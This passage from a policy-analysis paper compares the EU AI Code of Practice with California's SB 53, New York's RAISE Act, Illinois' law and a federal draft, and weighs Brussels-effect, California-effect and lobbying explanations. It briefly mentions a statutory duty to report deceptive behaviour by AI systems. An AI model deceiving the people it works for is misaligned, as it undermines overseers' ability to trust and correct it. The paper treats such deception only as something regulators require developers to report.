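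The amendment moved New York's law further from the Code in several ways. The June bill barred the release of dangerous models, gave authorities access to almost the whole protocol and required test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests. The Code has a counterpart to each of these provisions, but the amended Act makes none of them a firm duty.

The rule on stolen weights changed in the same way. The June bill would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft of a model's weights demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The amended Act follows SB 53 and requires no report until the theft has caused harm, whereas the Code requires one within five days even if nobody has been hurt.

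The switch from a spending test to a revenue test also changed which companies face the fullest duties. City & State notes that some developers spend heavily but earn little, and that the spending test would have covered Chinese companies with lower revenues. Under the amended Act, these companies may still be frontier developers with the basic transparency report and incident duties, but they are exempt from the framework and risk summary requirements.

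### What New York kept and added

The 72-hour deadline was the sponsors' main success, and the "reasonable belief" wording comes almost unchanged from the June bill. That wording matters as much as the number of hours, because a developer that has strong signs of an incident can't delay its report until it has finished investigating. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), Hochul's memorandum accepted that developers might describe the limits of their knowledge when an unaffiliated company had modified the model. The amended Act has no express provision on this.

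The sponsors also changed the framework clause to require developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, instead of how they "approach" them. City & State counts this among the lawmakers' gains, but Gluck suggests in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the change of verb may have no practical effect. The requirement of detail could matter more, because it gives the state a ground for challenging a vague framework. SB 53 contained a similar requirement in July 2025, but California's legislature later removed it.

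New York's largest addition is a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office receives the incident reports and the summaries on internal use, and it can write rules to implement the Act. California gave its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. New York's office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements, so the duties could grow without a new statute.

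Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model gets a new owner or the information changes materially. The statement lists the company's business names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50 per cent or more.

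These developers also share the cost of running the scheme, through what Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as a pro rata assessment. SB 53 has no equivalent to New York's filing duty. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid assessment. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

The Attorney General still brings cases over the main duties, but the maximum penalties are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of those in the June bill. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents.

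New York also kept two limits from its June bill. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities' academic research. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the territorial limit may help the Act survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that restricts states' power to burden interstate trade.

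New York left out SB 53's whistleblower protections and its encouragement to match industry best practice in transparency reports and to report incidents involving less powerful models. Although Hochul spoke of a unified benchmark, New York's law has no clause that accepts an incident report filed in California. Like SB 53, it lets the regulator recognise federal reporting rules but not foreign ones, so a report written for the AI Office doesn't satisfy it either.

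### Looking for clauses closer to the Code

The best evidence that New York drew directly on the Code would be a clause closer to the Code than to SB 53. The amended Act has three plausible candidates.

The most visible difference is the incident deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days under SB 53. The Code requires a signatory to report when it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused a serious harm. New York's "reasonable belief" is closer to this than SB 53's rule, which starts the 15 days at discovery. But New York's wording was already in the June bill, and the 72-hour period matches none of the Code's deadlines and goes back at least to SB 1047.

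The second candidate is in the rulemaking clause, which lets the office require "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office." SB 53 has no such duty, while the Code requires signatories to send the AI Office the full framework. The June bill is again a closer source, since it required developers to send a redacted protocol to two state agencies and to show them the rest on request. The amendment made part of that duty something the regulator may choose to impose.

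The same clause lets the office consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information". This match is the hardest to trace to an American text, because the Code requires follow-up reports on an incident, while SB 53 and the June bill require only a first report. But the resemblance is slight. New York's clause sets no schedule and doesn't require a root cause analysis, and follow-up reports are an obvious thing for a regulator to want. Cooley notes that the Department of Financial Services already receives cyber incident reports from the companies it supervises, and that experience is a more likely influence than the Code.

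Like the AI Office, the new office specialises in AI and receives developers' reports. SB 1047 had proposed a Board of Frontier Models in 2024, however, so American lawmakers already had the idea of a specialist regulator. The ownership filings and fees have no close counterpart in the Code.

No clause in the amended Act therefore shows direct borrowing from Europe, and any European content most likely came through California's law, which had little of it. The best-documented European influence on SB 53 concerned how the law's scope adapts to new technology, and New York did not copy even the weakened provision on this that California kept. New York's office can recommend updates to the Act, but the clause, unlike California's, doesn't mention international standards. The Act uses that phrase only in its list of framework subjects, where New York copied it from SB 53.

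New York's June bill also weakens the case for European influence on California. SB 53 gained its yearly review of the framework in September 2025, after the final Code had appeared, so the Code could have been the source. But the June version of the RAISE Act already required a yearly review, and the California committee was consulting that bill by July. California may have taken the requirement from New York, in which case Hochul's amendment brought it back to New York in California's wording.

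## Testing the Brussels effect explanation

Few clauses in SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act trace back to the Code. The EU could still have influenced both laws, because its rules can also spread through companies that find it easier to follow them everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this process in *The Brussels Effect* (2012).

### Bradford's theory

In *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford distinguishes two forms of the Brussels effect. In the de facto form, a company changes its products or conduct to satisfy EU rules and then does the same in other markets, although no law there requires it. Dow Chemical, for example, announced that all its products would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, including those sold elsewhere. In the de jure form, other governments write the EU's rules into their own law. Bradford expects companies to drive this too, because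 exporters that have paid to comply have a reason to lobby their home governments to impose the same rules on competitors that sell only at home.

She gives five conditions. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. It must regulate targets that can't escape by moving, such as consumer markets. Companies must also find it impossible or unprofitable to split their products or conduct by market.

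In 2014 Bradford thought the EU's influence abroad was mostly an accidental by-product of building its single market. But in an interview with El Correo Gallego (*Anu Bradford, jurista*, 2026), she said European lawmakers had passed many of their AI rules hoping they would have effects outside the EU.

### A forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They defined the effect more broadly than Bradford, counting any spread of EU rules, whether or not market forces caused it. They thought both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the Act. They expected that large American companies would probably also follow the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, outside the EU. They thought the US federal government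 was much less likely to adopt European rules, but found it plausible that some would spread to the states, notably California, which already had a data protection law similar to the EU's.

The forecast about legislation has held up fairly well. Congress has passed no counterpart to the AI Act, and California's drafters acknowledged taking one idea from it, about adapting a law's scope as technology changes. The forecast about high-risk systems can't be tested yet. On 27 July 2026, a new regulation postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*.

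The forecast is a poor guide to the Code, however, because the 2021 proposal contained no special rules for general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that lawmakers might add some. They also suggested that developers of such models might follow EU rules worldwide, but they were less confident about this than about high-risk systems.

### The first four conditions

Frontier developers satisfy the market condition better than most industries. Bradford puts the EU market at 450 million consumers, but her market condition depends on how much a company sells there compared with elsewhere. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so its rules on recycling vehicles hardly affected them. Most leading American AI developers, by contrast, signed the Code, which they would have had little reason to do if they had planned to leave the EU market.

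The AI Office couldn't fine a developer until August 2026, ten months after Newsom signed SB 53 and four months after Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act. While the states were writing their laws, companies were only preparing for European enforcement, though they had good reason to. Penalties for most breaches of the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Fine notes in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

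The EU's rules are stricter than the states' on most points. The Code has a rule for deciding whether to release a model and minimum standards for security, but California requires more publication and more regular reports on internal use. Bradford anticipated that in such cases, a company that can't separate its markets may follow the strictest part of each law, and so do more than any one government requires. If developers did this, both California and the EU would be shaping their conduct.

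The EU was not always stricter than the states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concludes that SB 1047 would probably never have been introduced in Europe. EU lawmakers never considered the bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. More recently, Bradford has warned that postponing parts of the AI Act sends confusing signals about the EU's commitment to its rules. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* describes American pressure for further changes to EU digital law. But the postponement left the duties underlying the Code in place.

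The condition that companies can't escape the rules by relocating is easily met. A developer that moves its head office or data centres out of the EU still has to comply if it wants to sell to customers there. The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that place their products on the EU market, as The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* points out.

### Can a developer keep a safety process for Europe alone?

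Bradford describes three reasons a company may be unable to split its conduct by market. The first is cost, as with Dow's chemicals. The second is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the two American companies couldn't merge in the United States alone, even though the American authorities had approved the deal. The third is technical, as when Google couldn't isolate the data it collected in Europe and had to adjust its practices worldwide.

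Testing a frontier model for only one market is hard, for both technical and cost reasons. A developer usually trains one model and sells access to it in many countries. If it tests that model for help with biological weapons because the Code requires it, it has also tested the model that Americans use. Training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive. Security is even harder to limit to one market, because a thief who copies the weights from an American server gets the same model as one who copies them from a European server.

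Safeguards that operate while people use a model are easier to vary by region. For example, a developer could block requests for help with hacking only when they come from Europe. But someone elsewhere could use the unblocked version to attack a European hospital, so the developer would struggle to persuade the AI Office that the risk was acceptable.

Paperwork is the part of compliance that developers can most easily confine to Europe. They submit the Model Report and incident reports to the AI Office in confidence. They could also give the Office a detailed framework and publish a shorter, more general policy for everyone else.

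A de facto Brussels effect is therefore most likely in testing and security, where outsiders can see little of it, and least likely in documents, which are most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. Even if the Code changed how developers tested their models everywhere, they would not need to publish a framework in California until California required one.

Some evidence suggests that American companies pay attention to the AI Act. An opinion article in The Brussels Times cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mentioned the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, and more of these were in the United States than in any other country. But a company that sells in Europe has to take account of the Act, so mentioning it doesn't show that the company follows it elsewhere. The same article says that some American firms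 responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services. Changes in developers' published safety policies after they signed the Code would be better evidence.

### Releases that come late to Europe, or not at all

If a developer releases a model in the United States in March and in the EU in June, whether the delay counts against the theory depends on what the developer did in between. If it improved its safeguards and then applied them everywhere, the EU's rules spread after a delay. If it only finished its paperwork for the AI Office, the delay shows that the company can handle this part of compliance for Europe alone. If it built a weaker or safer version for Europe and didn't change the American one, the fifth condition has failed.

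A developer that never releases the model in the EU is a clearer counterexample. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish a company's decision to stay in the EU market from its decision to sell the same product elsewhere. A company that leaves has no EU version to sell elsewhere. However, withholding one model is weaker evidence than leaving the EU market, because the developer may still follow EU rules for its other models.

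Europeans who couldn't use the Mythos and Fable models had no reason to blame the AI Act. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos to a group of vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, according to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked access to Mythos and Fable for people who weren't US citizens.

### Scoring the de jure predictions

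If the states had adopted European rules, their laws and the official papers behind them should show it in at least four ways.

| Prediction | Evidence from California and New York | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bill analyses cite European rules | The Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis of SB 53 credits the AI Act as an inspiration for adapting the law's scope, but doesn't mention the Code. The Senate's September analysis doesn't mention the EU. | Partly correct, for the AI Act only |
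| The laws use European wording | Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act contains a distinctive phrase traceable to the Code. | Wrong |
| The laws use European thresholds | Both states use 10^26 operations, not the EU's 10^25. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports matches one in the AI Act, but such deadlines are common. | Wrong on compute, undecided on the deadline |
| The laws accept compliance with EU rules | Both states let a regulator recognise federal rules on incident reporting, but not foreign ones. | Wrong |

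The lack of citations is the least damaging of these results for the Brussels effect explanation, since American drafters may have had political reasons not to acknowledge borrowing from Europe. In 2026, CSIS still thought it necessary to urge the federal government not to regard the state laws as imports of EU-style rules. The different compute threshold isn't decisive either, because a state can adopt a European method and choose its own number.

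The missing wording is harder to explain as an attempt to hide the source, because drafters seldom rewrite every clause to do that. The failure to recognise EU compliance is also some evidence against the Brussels effect explanation. OpenAI had publicly proposed such recognition before the legislature's final vote, asking Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies that signed the Code as complying with state rules.

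Bradford's explanation of why companies would lobby for European rules at home also fits this industry poorly. It depends on exporters competing with companies that sell only at home and so avoid the EU's costs. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on perhaps five to eight companies, nearly all of them multinationals. These companies had few rivals that sold only in the US, so they would have gained little from making such rivals follow the Code.

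### The case for European influence, and the objections

Several commentators nevertheless think the states are following the EU. Fine writes that California "once again followed suit" after the EU, as it had with its privacy law after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that state laws are pulling American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. The timing partly supports them, because the AI Act had already created duties to assess risks and report incidents when the states wrote their laws. Some of the people who advised California had also helped to draft the Code.

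The Brussels effect explanation is strongest as an account of how the state laws passed. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that it costs less to adopt an EU rule once companies already follow it, which makes opposition harder to justify. The sponsors of New York's bill used this argument when they cited the companies' signatures on the Code as proof that the bill was workable. The EU could have helped the states pass their laws in this way even if they took no wording from it.

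But both bills became weaker after companies began signing the Code. California dropped its audit requirement and narrowed its definition of an incident, and Hochul removed New York's ban on dangerous releases. It is plausible that the Code prevented further cuts or a veto, but this remains unproved, and nobody involved in either final decision has said it did.

Despite her opening comparison, Fine finds that SB 53 and the AI Act have little in common beyond being governance frameworks. The AI Act regulates developers and many of the organisations that use AI, and it requires high-risk systems to pass an assessment before they go on sale. SB 53 applies only to developers of the largest models. This is a strong objection to the claim that California copied the AI Act as a whole, but a weaker one to the claim that it copied the Code, whose Safety and Security chapter also concerns only a few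 developers.

CSIS offers a more complete alternative, attributing the similarity to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaign groups influenced several sets of rules between 2023 and 2025. It also argues that the first influential document on frontier AI was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order gave the states their compute threshold and, according to CSIS, became a benchmark for the negotiators then writing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. On this point, influence may have run from the United States to Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they didn't expect the US to pass stricter laws than the EU, but if CSIS is right, an American rule can influence Brussels without being stricter.

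Laura Caroli, who co-wrote the report, now advises the Socialists and Democrats group in the European Parliament, so she has no obvious reason to play down the EU's influence. But the report is meant to persuade a federal government hostile to regulation to build on the state laws, which is easier if those laws look American. Its list of shared participants also shows only that ideas could have travelled. Siegmann and Anderljung warned in 2022 that it is difficult to tell European influence apart from two governments responding to the same problem.

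Statements by SB 53's sponsors also suggest that the bill's origins were not European. They credited the California report and the companies' voluntary commitments, and Senator Scott Wiener's office promoted the duty to report deceptive behaviour by AI systems as a world first. Sponsors have an interest in making a bill look both local and original, but here the bill's wording supports their claims.

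### The California effect

Bradford built her theory on the older "California effect", which she traces to 1995 work by the political scientist David Vogel. California has a large market and tends to set strict consumer and environmental rules. Companies that want to sell there must meet its standards, and they often save money by using the same standards for everything they make. California can therefore set rules for other states in the same way the EU can for other countries.

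In *SB 53: What California's New AI Safety Law Means for Developers*, Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab expects the law to have this effect. He notes that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are based in California, but warns that some might leave if they find the rules too burdensome. Headquarters give California less power than the customers in Vogel's theory would, because companies can move their offices.

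The wording of later laws is better evidence of California's influence. Before passing SB 53 in September 2025, the legislature lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries in its definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50. According to CSIS, New York, Illinois and a pending Massachusetts bill later adopted the figure of 50. New York and the Massachusetts bill also adopted California's $500 million revenue test. The EU has no equivalent to either number, so the states can't have taken them from Brussels.

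But the spread to New York differed from the process Vogel described. His theory explains how a strict state raises standards elsewhere, whereas New York weakened its bill to match California's. CSIS calls this a "lock-in effect", in which other legislatures moved quickly towards California's less controversial law once it had passed. Michigan's House Bill 4668 is an exception so far, because its coverage still depends on how much a developer spends on computing, as New York's did before Hochul's rewrite.

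### Illinois and the requirement for audits

Illinois offers a cleaner test than California because its legislature could study both the final Code and SB 53 before it acted. The legislature enrolled Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 29 May 2026, more than ten months after the Code was published (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

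The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly copies California's law. It requires a "frontier AI framework", transparency reports before release and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, all under California's names. Its definition of catastrophic risk repeats California's phrase "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model". Two law firm publications, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, describe the act as modelled largely on the laws of California and New York.

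A third firm, Cooley, lists parts of the EU AI Act beside the California and New York laws in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) and writes that Illinois "builds on these existing frameworks". This is the best support for a European contribution to SB 315, but Cooley compares legal duties and doesn't identify any clause that the drafters took from the EU.

The main novelty is that, from 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. No other state requires this, and neither does the AI Act or the Code. The Code's outside evaluators test models rather than the company's compliance.

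American drafters had several domestic precedents for the audit. SB 1047 and the July 2025 version of SB 53 contained one, and so does Michigan's pending bill. Another Illinois proposal, State Representative Daniel Didech's House Bill 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also provided for third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to the Illinois General Assembly's synopsis. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms. Illinois could have borrowed the idea from there, but no source connects the two, and the American bills are much closer in subject and wording.

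The audit may spread beyond Illinois without further legislation, because a developer that keeps one framework for the whole country can't easily have an auditor examine only the part that concerns Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all of them. Levi and colleagues instead see an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. The two descriptions are compatible, because the laws differ but a company can satisfy all three by following the strictest requirement on each subject, much as Bradford predicted for companies facing several regulators.

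### The federal draft

The same pattern appears in Congress. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. CSIS finds that its section on frontier models has the same core elements as the state bills. The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years, so companies would follow one federal version of the rules instead of several state versions.

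Under the draft, developers would report their safety measures and incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. The Center would license private organisations to audit the development of large models. CSIS traces this arrangement to laws in Virginia and Connecticut, so it has an American source as well.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center finds striking similarities between the draft and European law. Both define the products and companies they cover, require checks before a product goes on sale, and make companies report serious incidents to a public authority. But the Center compares the draft with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, not with the Code, and the features it lists are common in product safety law. The Center itself places the draft in the tradition of the American Consumer Product Safety Act. It also finds the draft stricter than EU law on one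 point, because the draft requires an independent assessment, while European manufacturers can often declare their own products compliant.

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in 2022 that if EU rules could spread, so could California's, and that a "California effect" might shape federal regulation. That is closer to what is now happening. The federal draft isn't yet law, but its drafters could have used the Code's structure and instead chose one that the states had already tried.

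## Testing the explanation that developers shaped both regimes

If California and New York took little from the EU, their laws may resemble the Code because the same companies shaped all three. This explanation combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that lawmakers copied what developers were already doing, which could have happened without any lobbying. The second is that developers lobbied to keep the law at that level, so that it would require little they hadn't already promised.

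### What developers had promised by 2024

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", an idea taken from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and required stricter security and safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, scored models from low to critical risk in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI said it would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defined "Critical Capability Levels" and set intervals for testing whether a model was approaching one.

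In the same month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

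These documents predate the first draft of the Code, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates to November 2024. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies also predate SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024. Between them, the documents contain most of what the Code and SB 53 share on frameworks: capability thresholds, safeguards tied to them, protection for model weights and some role for outside testers. The Code's rule against going ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable also has a precedent in the Seoul commitments. SB 53 has no such rule, so on this point it requires less than what 16 companies had promised more than a year earlier.

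However, none of these documents set a deadline for reporting incidents to a public authority, so company policy can't be the source of the Code's reporting periods or California's 15-day deadline.

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared much more of the Code with company practice in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*. For each measure in the safety and security section of the third draft, they collected relevant passages from more than a dozen companies' public documents, including safety frameworks and model cards. For most of the measures, they found them from at least five companies.

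Stelling and colleagues warn that their comparison does not show whether any company complies with the law, and they take no view on what the Code or the companies ought to require. A relevant passage can also fall well short of the measure it is matched to. For example, a company that describes using outside testers sets a precedent for outside testing, but not for the Code's requirement to use it on nearly every new kind of model. Five companies out of more than a dozen is also a minority.

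Some of the overlap may also show the Code influencing the companies. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, all in the sample, published their first frameworks in February 2025, when two drafts of the Code were already public. They had a Seoul deadline to meet, but their staff could also have read the drafts. Only the documents from 2023 through October 2024 predate the first draft.

Still, the claim that lawmakers copied existing practice is well supported for frameworks and model reports. The Code's drafters named industry best practice as a source. Senator Wiener's office said much the same of SB 53, adding in a release on the California Senate's website that the bill aimed to "establish a level playing field". That aim makes sense only if some developers were already doing what the bill would require and others weren't.

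### Developers' access to the Code's drafters

The lobbying claim is harder to test, because a company may ask for a change and get it without having caused it. Plenty of evidence shows that developers had access to the Code's drafting process, but rather less shows that their lobbying affected the Code.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, drew on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobby papers. Companies that build general-purpose models attended dedicated workshops with the chairs who were writing the Code. Fifteen of these companies, nearly half, were American. Some 350 other organisations were limited to larger online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and couldn't unmute themselves. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant,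 officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers, which was true by headcount.

Developers' privileged access seems to have lasted until the end of drafting. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) said on 30 June that leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest text. *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would show OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others the final version on 2 July, eight days before the public saw it.

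Nemitz and Oueslati, one of them a former Commission director, also explain why the companies had leverage. Some officials had come to judge the Code's success by whether big companies signed it, so a company could push for a weaker text by threatening not to sign. The US government also put pressure on the Commission in a letter that Kroet reported in April.

Campaigners also worried about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported on a planned complaint to the European Ombudsman about their conflicts of interest. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a contract from Microsoft to speed up the use of its Copilot assistant in French companies. But insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised written comments. The consultants could have slanted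 a summary, though nobody has produced an example.

### What changed in the Code

One change can be traced to particular companies with some confidence. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, each asked the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the list of risks that every signatory must assess to a list of optional ones, and the third draft did so. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice worries former AI* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act then protested that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

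The companies' other well-documented success was on copyright, where the Code's third draft replaced several duties with "reasonable efforts". One non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had also resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. SB 53 covers neither discrimination nor copyright, so the companies' clearest victories in Brussels can't explain why the Code's safety rules look like California's.

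The changes between the third and final drafts matter more here because several concern safety. Freshfields compared the two drafts and found that some requirements became stricter and others looser.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 | Effect on signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Meet at least "SL3", a security level defined by the research organisation RAND | Set and justify an appropriate security goal; SL3 is an optional reference point | Looser |
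| Published summaries | Expected for every model with systemic risk | Not needed for models as safe as an earlier one | Looser |
| Incident records | Keep for three years | Keep for five years | Stricter |
| Technical documentation | Keep for 12 months after the model's retirement | Keep for ten years after its release | Usually stricter |
| Copyright measures | Qualified by "best efforts" or "reasonable efforts" | Mostly firm commitments | Stricter |

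The final text cut the number of safety commitments from 16 to 10, but Freshfields attributes this to merging commitments rather than deleting them. Removing RAND's SL3 also weakened the Code less than it seems to have. SL3 describes protection against well-resourced non-state attackers, and the final Code still requires signatories to plan for a skilled group of that kind.

Just before the Code was published, MLex reported that a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament had complained of "the last-minute removal of key areas", including public transparency. "Removal" is too strong, because the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had already limited publication to what was necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risks, and the final version keeps a narrower form of that duty. But the timing does fit the lobbying claim, since the companies had late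 access to the text and developers commonly resist publication requirements. The evidence still lacks a paper in which a named company asks for either of the two relaxations on safety.

Companies also lost on copyright in the final round, after winning in the previous one. Technology businesses pressed the Commission to delay enforcement of the AI Act, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, but the Commission refused.

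### Support and opposition in the states

In California, developers didn't act as a bloc. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it would have preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the bill could go further, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. He had been less keen on SB 1047 because he feared its precise tests would soon go out of date. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* adds that the company wanted more detailed testing requirements and saw gaps in the compute threshold.

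Anthropic also shaped the text to some degree, because the committee took its revenue test from the company's July proposal. But Anthropic wanted a law, and a company that already publishes a framework loses little when its competitors have to publish one too. Amodei seems to have known that people might suspect the company's motives, and told KQED that Anthropic didn't want "to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition".

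By contrast, two trade associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright in July and were still listed as opponents in September. Two others, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it further.

The bill's opponents got much of what they wanted. In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways in which the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The best known are that it dropped the audit requirement, lowered the penalties and tightened the definition of an incident. Among the less noticed changes, dangerous information no longer counts towards catastrophic risk if people can find something substantially similar outside an AI model, which partly meets the Chamber of Commerce's request for a "marginal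 risk" test. A fall in share value no longer counts as property damage, honest and reasonable mistakes no longer break the ban on misleading statements, and cities and counties may not regulate frontier models themselves.

This list of changes is better evidence for the lobbying claim than anything from Brussels, because the committee says the changes were made in response to the opposition. But the list doesn't match each change to the group that asked for it, and the opponents hadn't dropped their objections by the time of the hearing. The committee acknowledged that some might not have had time to update their positions.

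The cuts also fit this explanation. Most of the dropped duties were ones that few developers had accepted voluntarily, such as yearly compliance audits or reporting stolen weights before anyone was harmed. The requirements for frameworks and model cards, which the leading companies already produced, remained.

The case that developers shaped New York's law is weaker. Hochul removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. Both changes suited developers, but they may have had other causes. Hochul's stated reason was to match California, and by adopting SB 53's text she also adopted the concessions that opponents had already won there. Lobbying in Sacramento could therefore have shaped New York's law even if nobody had lobbied in Albany.

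### OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom

On 11 August 2025, a month after the final Code appeared, OpenAI asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed "a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP", meaning the Code, or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency. It made the request in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI would have qualified on both grounds, because it had announced that it would sign the Code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models for national security risks.

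Lehane, the company's Chief Global Affairs Officer, never mentions SB 53, though it was the obvious target. He argues that the requirements California was considering would duplicate similar ones in the Code, and that national bodies can carry out tests a state can't, because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. He adds that Chinese developers would probably ignore state law and benefit from the burden on their American rivals. He also asks California to exempt smaller developers.

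OpenAI (2025) published its own account the next day. The post reversed the letter's order, putting the federal agreement before the Code. It also mentioned only the US government's standards, whereas the letter had referred to standards adopted by "the US and EU". OpenAI may have valued the Code less as a model than as a convenient way to avoid a state law.

The proposal's weak point is that it depends on a company signing the Code, not on what the company does afterwards, and a signatory could later withdraw. California would have given more weight to signing the Code than the EU gives to following it. The third draft states that even adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act", and Freshfields notes that the final version would create no presumption of conformity even if the Commission formally adopted it.

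*The Safe Harbor Trap* (2025), a reply to the letter, argues that OpenAI confuses harmonisation with substitution. Governments that harmonise their rules align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork, but each keeps its power to enforce. Under substitution, a company that satisfies one set of rules automatically satisfies the other, so the second government has nothing to enforce. The reply adds that the Code leaves public disclosure largely optional, and that federal tests may be secret and cover only national security. It concedes that California shouldn't run its own tests on classified threats, but points out that a state doesn't need expertise in those threats to require companies to publish protocols and report incidents.

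*The Safe Harbor Trap* is a little unfair to the Code in treating it as merely voluntary. The AI Act's duties bind signatories in any case, and the Code is stricter than SB 53 on security and on decisions to release a model. But the Act's duties protect the European market, and only the AI Office can enforce them. Under OpenAI's proposal, Californians would have lost the right to read developers' frameworks, and the state would have lost the regular summaries on internal use.

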